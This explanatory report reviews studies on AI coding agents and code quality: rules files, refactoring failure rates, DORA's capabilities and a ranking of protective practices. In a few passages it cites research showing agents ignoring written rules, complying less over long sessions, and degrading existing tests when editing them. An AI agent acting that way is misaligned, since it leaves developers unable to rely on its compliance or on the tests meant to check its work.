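Configuration did not fully protect the projects that had it. Their complexity still rose by more than a quarter, though some of that may reflect bigger codebases. Duplication rose by 14%, equivalent to going from 5% duplicated lines to 5.7%. Codebase growth is less likely to explain this increase, because duplication is measured as a share of all lines. If configuration is a sign of a better-run team, these results fit the weaker version of amplification, in which good practice limits the damage, rather than the version in which good teams improve.

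### Three explanations for the gap

The researchers suggest that the files may guide the tool. If a rules file includes an instruction to use the existing price function, every agent that follows it writes one fewer duplicate. Alternatively, the files may only be a sign of a disciplined team, which reviews strictly, tests thoroughly, and would have kept its code simpler even without them. Or the files may speed up learning by giving everyone a shared record of what works with agents.

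The study can't distinguish between these explanations because teams chose whether to write the files. The configured projects were busier and better known, with a median of 389 pull requests compared with 87 in the others. The difference-in-differences method removes fixed differences between projects, but not differences in how teams respond to agents. A team with strict reviewers may reject tangled code from an agent with or without a rules file. The researchers also warn that configured projects may have used better models.

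Timing is another problem. The researchers took each project's level from a snapshot in November 2025, and only 3.8% of the configured projects in the main comparison, about seven of the 182, had a file before the month they adopted agents. In the rest, the files can't have guided the agents' earliest work unless they were added in that same month. The researchers argue that some teams wrote the files because quality was slipping, which would make the files look less useful than they are. The bias could also run the other way, because a team whose agents were producing good code had more reason to keep using the agents and write instructions for them.

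The finding that most files never change, at least in the corporate sample, is some evidence against the learning explanation, since a record of lessons should grow. But people can learn without updating a file. In his foreword for DORA, Gene Kim describes training at the travel company Booking.com, where developers who learned to give assistants clearer instructions and more context increased their merge requests (another name for pull requests) by up to 30%. This increase in output doesn't show whether their code got better.

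Experiments can test the guidance explanation separately by adding or removing the guidance file and changing nothing else. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files. With these files, agents explored and tested more, which shows that they followed the instructions, but they solved only about 2.4% more tasks on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Files written by an AI model raised costs by over 20% and did slightly worse than no file, though that difference could also be due to chance.

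Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times on 17 tasks and found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness. When the agents failed, it was mostly because they implemented features badly, and knowing more about the project would not have helped.

Both experiments measured whether the agent solved the task, while RAMP measured how tangled the code was afterwards. A rule such as "use the existing price function" could keep code simpler without helping an agent solve more tasks. The experiments therefore don't contradict the guidance explanation, but they don't directly support it either.

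### Code health and the 30% figure

How well AI tools work may also depend on a team's existing code. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues tested this in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) using CodeHealth, the maintainability score from 1 to 10 that Borg also used in the recipe experiment.

The researchers collected 5,000 correct Python solutions to programming-contest problems, each 60 to 120 lines long and with at least one sign of poor structure. Half were "healthy", with a score of 9 or more, and half scored lower. AI models refactored the programs to make them easier to maintain. The researchers then reran the contest's tests and counted a refactoring as broken if any test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, which cost more to run, refactored only 1,000 of the programs.

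| Model | Broken refactorings, healthy code | Broken refactorings, unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| GLM-4-32B | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% (difference not significant) |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% (difference not significant) |

CodeScene cited these results in a press release, *AI Coding Assistants Increase Defect Risk by 30% in Unhealthy Code* (2026), to claim that AI assistants raise defect risk by "at least 30 percent" in such code. In the paper, 30% is the largest *reduction* in risk on healthy code, found for Qwen, which means Qwen's risk was about 45% higher on unhealthy code. The increase ranged from 17% to 45% across the five smaller models, so "at least 30 percent" is wrong for two of them. The "defects" were failed tests after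 one AI refactoring of a short contest program, not faults that reached a company's customers.

The results for the stronger tools matter most to a professional team, but they are inconclusive. With only 1,000 programs, the researchers could have missed a modest difference. Claude Code's failure rate was low partly because it mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout, which rarely breaks anything or improves the score.

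Even for the smaller models, the CodeHealth score is a weak predictor of whether AI will break a particular file. When the researchers tried to predict broken refactorings from CodeHealth, program length and a measure of the model's uncertainty, their predictions scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People break tangled code too, and the experiment had no human group, so it can't show that AI is more likely to break it than a developer is.

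CodeScene sells CodeHealth, and both Borg and Tornhill work for the company. The press release also recommends CodeScene's tools, citing loveholidays, where code health fell after developers began using agents. According to CodeScene, the decline reversed once loveholidays added CodeScene's safeguards, and agents' share of the code grew from nothing to 50% in five months. CodeScene judges that success partly by its own CodeHealth score.

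### DORA's seven capabilities

DORA's researchers took a broader approach and asked which features of an organisation go with better results from AI. From 78 interviews, expert opinion and earlier research, they chose 15 candidate practices for the 2025 survey, and they kept seven. Storer and DeBellis (2025), in *Introducing the DORA AI Capabilities Model*, summarise them:

| Capability | What it means | Results with which AI use had a more favourable link |
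|---|---|---|
| Clear AI stance | Staff know which tools they may use and what the company expects | Individual effectiveness, organisational performance, friction at work |
| Healthy data | Internal data are good, easy to reach and not scattered | Organisational performance |
| Data that AI can reach | AI tools can draw on internal company information | Individual effectiveness, code quality |
| Strong version control | Developers commit often and readily undo changes | Individual effectiveness, team performance |
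| Small batches | Few lines per change, few changes per release, short tasks | Product performance, friction at work |
| Focus on users | The team puts users' experience first | Team performance |
| Good internal platform | Teams share reliable tools for building and running software | Organisational performance |

To get from survey answers to these claims, DORA combined each respondent's answers into scores for AI adoption and for each practice. It then looked for interactions, cases in which the link between AI and a result depends on the practice. In simplified form, the model is

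result = a + b × AI + c × practice + d × (AI × practice),

with the scores measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose b is 0.10 and d is 0.05. Someone whose AI adoption is one standard deviation higher then reports a result 0.15 higher if the practice is one standard deviation stronger than average, but only 0.05 higher if it is one standard deviation weaker. DORA kept the practices for which it found substantial evidence of an interaction.

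With 15 practices and ten main results, DORA could have tested up to 150 interactions, and some would look strong by chance. DORA reduces this risk by building into its models the assumption that interactions are small. But the survey has only one round of answers, so it can't rule out that teams do well with AI first and connect it to more company data afterwards. The score for data that AI can reach also counts how often people put company information into prompts, so it partly measures AI use. DORA therefore describes its findings as comparisons rather than effects.

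Only one of the seven capabilities on DORA's list, AI-accessible data, strengthened the link between AI use and better code. DORA doesn't report that any of the seven weakened the link between AI use and unstable releases, and it notes that relying on rollbacks doesn't directly reduce instability.

Code review and automated testing aren't on the list, but they may still be important, because the method identifies practices that change the effect of AI and can miss those that help everyone equally. For example, if good tests prevent as many failures for people who use AI as for those who don't, the benefit appears in c and d is zero.

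Working in small batches has the most support from evidence outside the survey. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers had more trouble with larger changes, and a release that contains more changes has more ways to fail. But DORA's own results are mixed, because people working in small batches reported a smaller gain in their own effectiveness from AI. DORA thinks this is because AI makes people feel effective by producing a lot of code quickly, and it considers the better product worth the smaller gain.

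Two others have partial support. Yang and colleagues' work on private codebases showed how often reviewers need knowledge from outside the changed lines. That is a reason to give AI tools access to it, though the trials of instruction files found little gain. Quick rollbacks shorten failures, whether or not they change the number of failures. The evidence for the other four is little more than survey answers and company anecdotes.

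### A ranking of practices by their evidence

The list below ranks practices by the strength of the evidence that they protect code quality when AI raises output. No study has compared the practices directly, so one low on the list may still have a large effect. A well-run team already has automated tests and works in small batches, so its main concern is whether it keeps doing both as output grows.

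| Practice | Evidence | What a team could measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Small changes | Moderate | Lines per pull request, changes per release, and open pull requests per reviewer |
| 2. Tests that catch mistakes | Moderate | Mutation score for the most important code, and how often a pull request alters an expected answer |
| 3. Rules on which changes may skip human review | Limited | Faults found in a random sample of the skipped changes |
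| 4. Code in good condition | Limited | Complexity of the functions that developers edit most |
| 5. Written standards for agents | Weak | Share of rules with an automatic check, and how often agents break them |
| 6. Targets that don't reward output alone | Very weak | Share of changes with a substantive review, reported beside output |

A reviewer can follow all of a small change, and a team can trace a failure more easily when little has changed. Kraishan found at least one possible security weakness in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, compared with 2.5% of Codex's. The median Claude Code pull request was almost eight times as long, which may account for much of the gap, since the agents showed only negligible differences in suspect patterns per line.

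Keeping changes small is not enough if people start too many of them. CircleCI's newsletter, Confident Commit, reports that oversized changes had become less of a problem by August 2026, but that activity on unmerged branches had grown 40% since the first quarter and most teams were not delivering faster. A limit on open pull requests would address this buildup of unmerged work. No trial has randomly assigned AI-using teams to keep their changes small, so the evidence is not strong.

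**Tests can stop an agent from building on its own faulty work**, which was the main source of trouble in Pan and colleagues' experiment. But Milanese and colleagues found that pull requests in which agents modified existing tests added more test smells (signs of a badly designed test) than comparable ones by people, though the difference was not significant for individual tests. This is another reason to have a person review agents' edits to existing tests, though it doesn't justify barring agents from making them.

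**Rules on which changes may skip human review.** When a team produces more changes than its reviewers have time to check carefully, some will get less attention. A rule written in advance lets reviewers focus on the changes where a fault would do the most harm. Without one, the attention a change gets depends on how busy reviewers are when it arrives. Meta's RADAR shows that such a rule can work at scale for low-risk changes, though we can't tell from its figures how many faults human reviewers would have caught.

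A smaller team can find out by having someone carefully review a random sample of the changes that skipped review. If 2% of those changes contain a serious fault that a careful reader would notice, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. A team that finds none in 150 has good reason to keep its rule, and one that finds several knows which kinds of change to start reviewing again.

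**Code in good condition.** Agents copy the patterns around them and can break tangled code more easily than clean code, but the clearest evidence comes from the smaller models that Borg and colleagues tested. The code cleanliness study described earlier found that clean code helped agents only slightly.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) gives some indirect support from infrastructure code, which sets up servers and cloud services. It matched 2,645 pairs of pull requests from the same repositories and periods. Agents introduced signs of poor practice in 10.4% of their pull requests, and people in 10.3% of theirs. The rate varied with the kind of task and the repository, but not detectably with whether an agent or a person wrote the code. This is consistent with agents mostly adopting the standards of the project they work in, but it could also happen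 if teams reject anything worse before it becomes a pull request.

**Written standards for agents.** RAMP is the main evidence that written standards help, though the cause of its results is uncertain. A standards file is easy to write, but having one doesn't mean it is good. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found at least one flaw, such as excessive length or conflicting instructions, in 91 of 100 popular projects.

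Out-of-date rules can do harm because agents may follow them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes an experiment in which Claude Code and Codex followed a stale file in about 90% of their choices, even though the code had since changed. Adding one sentence made most of their choices match the code. If the business changes the order of discounts but the shop's file still says to apply the percentage discount first, agents may keep writing the old rule into new features.

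Agents also ignore some rules, and they comply less in longer sessions, according to research reviewed in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026). *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that without automatic checks, a missed instruction may go unnoticed. In *ContextCov* (2026), a language model turns each written rule into a small program that tests whether the agent's work obeys it. Compliance reached 88.3% with these checks, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. A team should therefore write a check for any rule that matters, such as the shop's ban on negative prices, rather than rely on the file. Rules that no program can judge, such as when to split a function, still need a reviewer.

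**Targets that don't reward output alone.** A target for merged pull requests gives people a reason to hurry every step before the merge. This practice ranks last because the evidence that such targets harm review comes from the one company He and colleagues studied, where the target coincided with several other changes. But such a target works against every other practice in the table, since careful review, better tests and cleaning up old code all take time that it doesn't count. Small changes and better tests may even appear to improve while they get worse, because a developer under pressure can split one change into five that make no sense separately, or ask an agent for fifty tests that check nothing. A team with such a target should therefore read a few of its small changes and new tests each month as well as count them.
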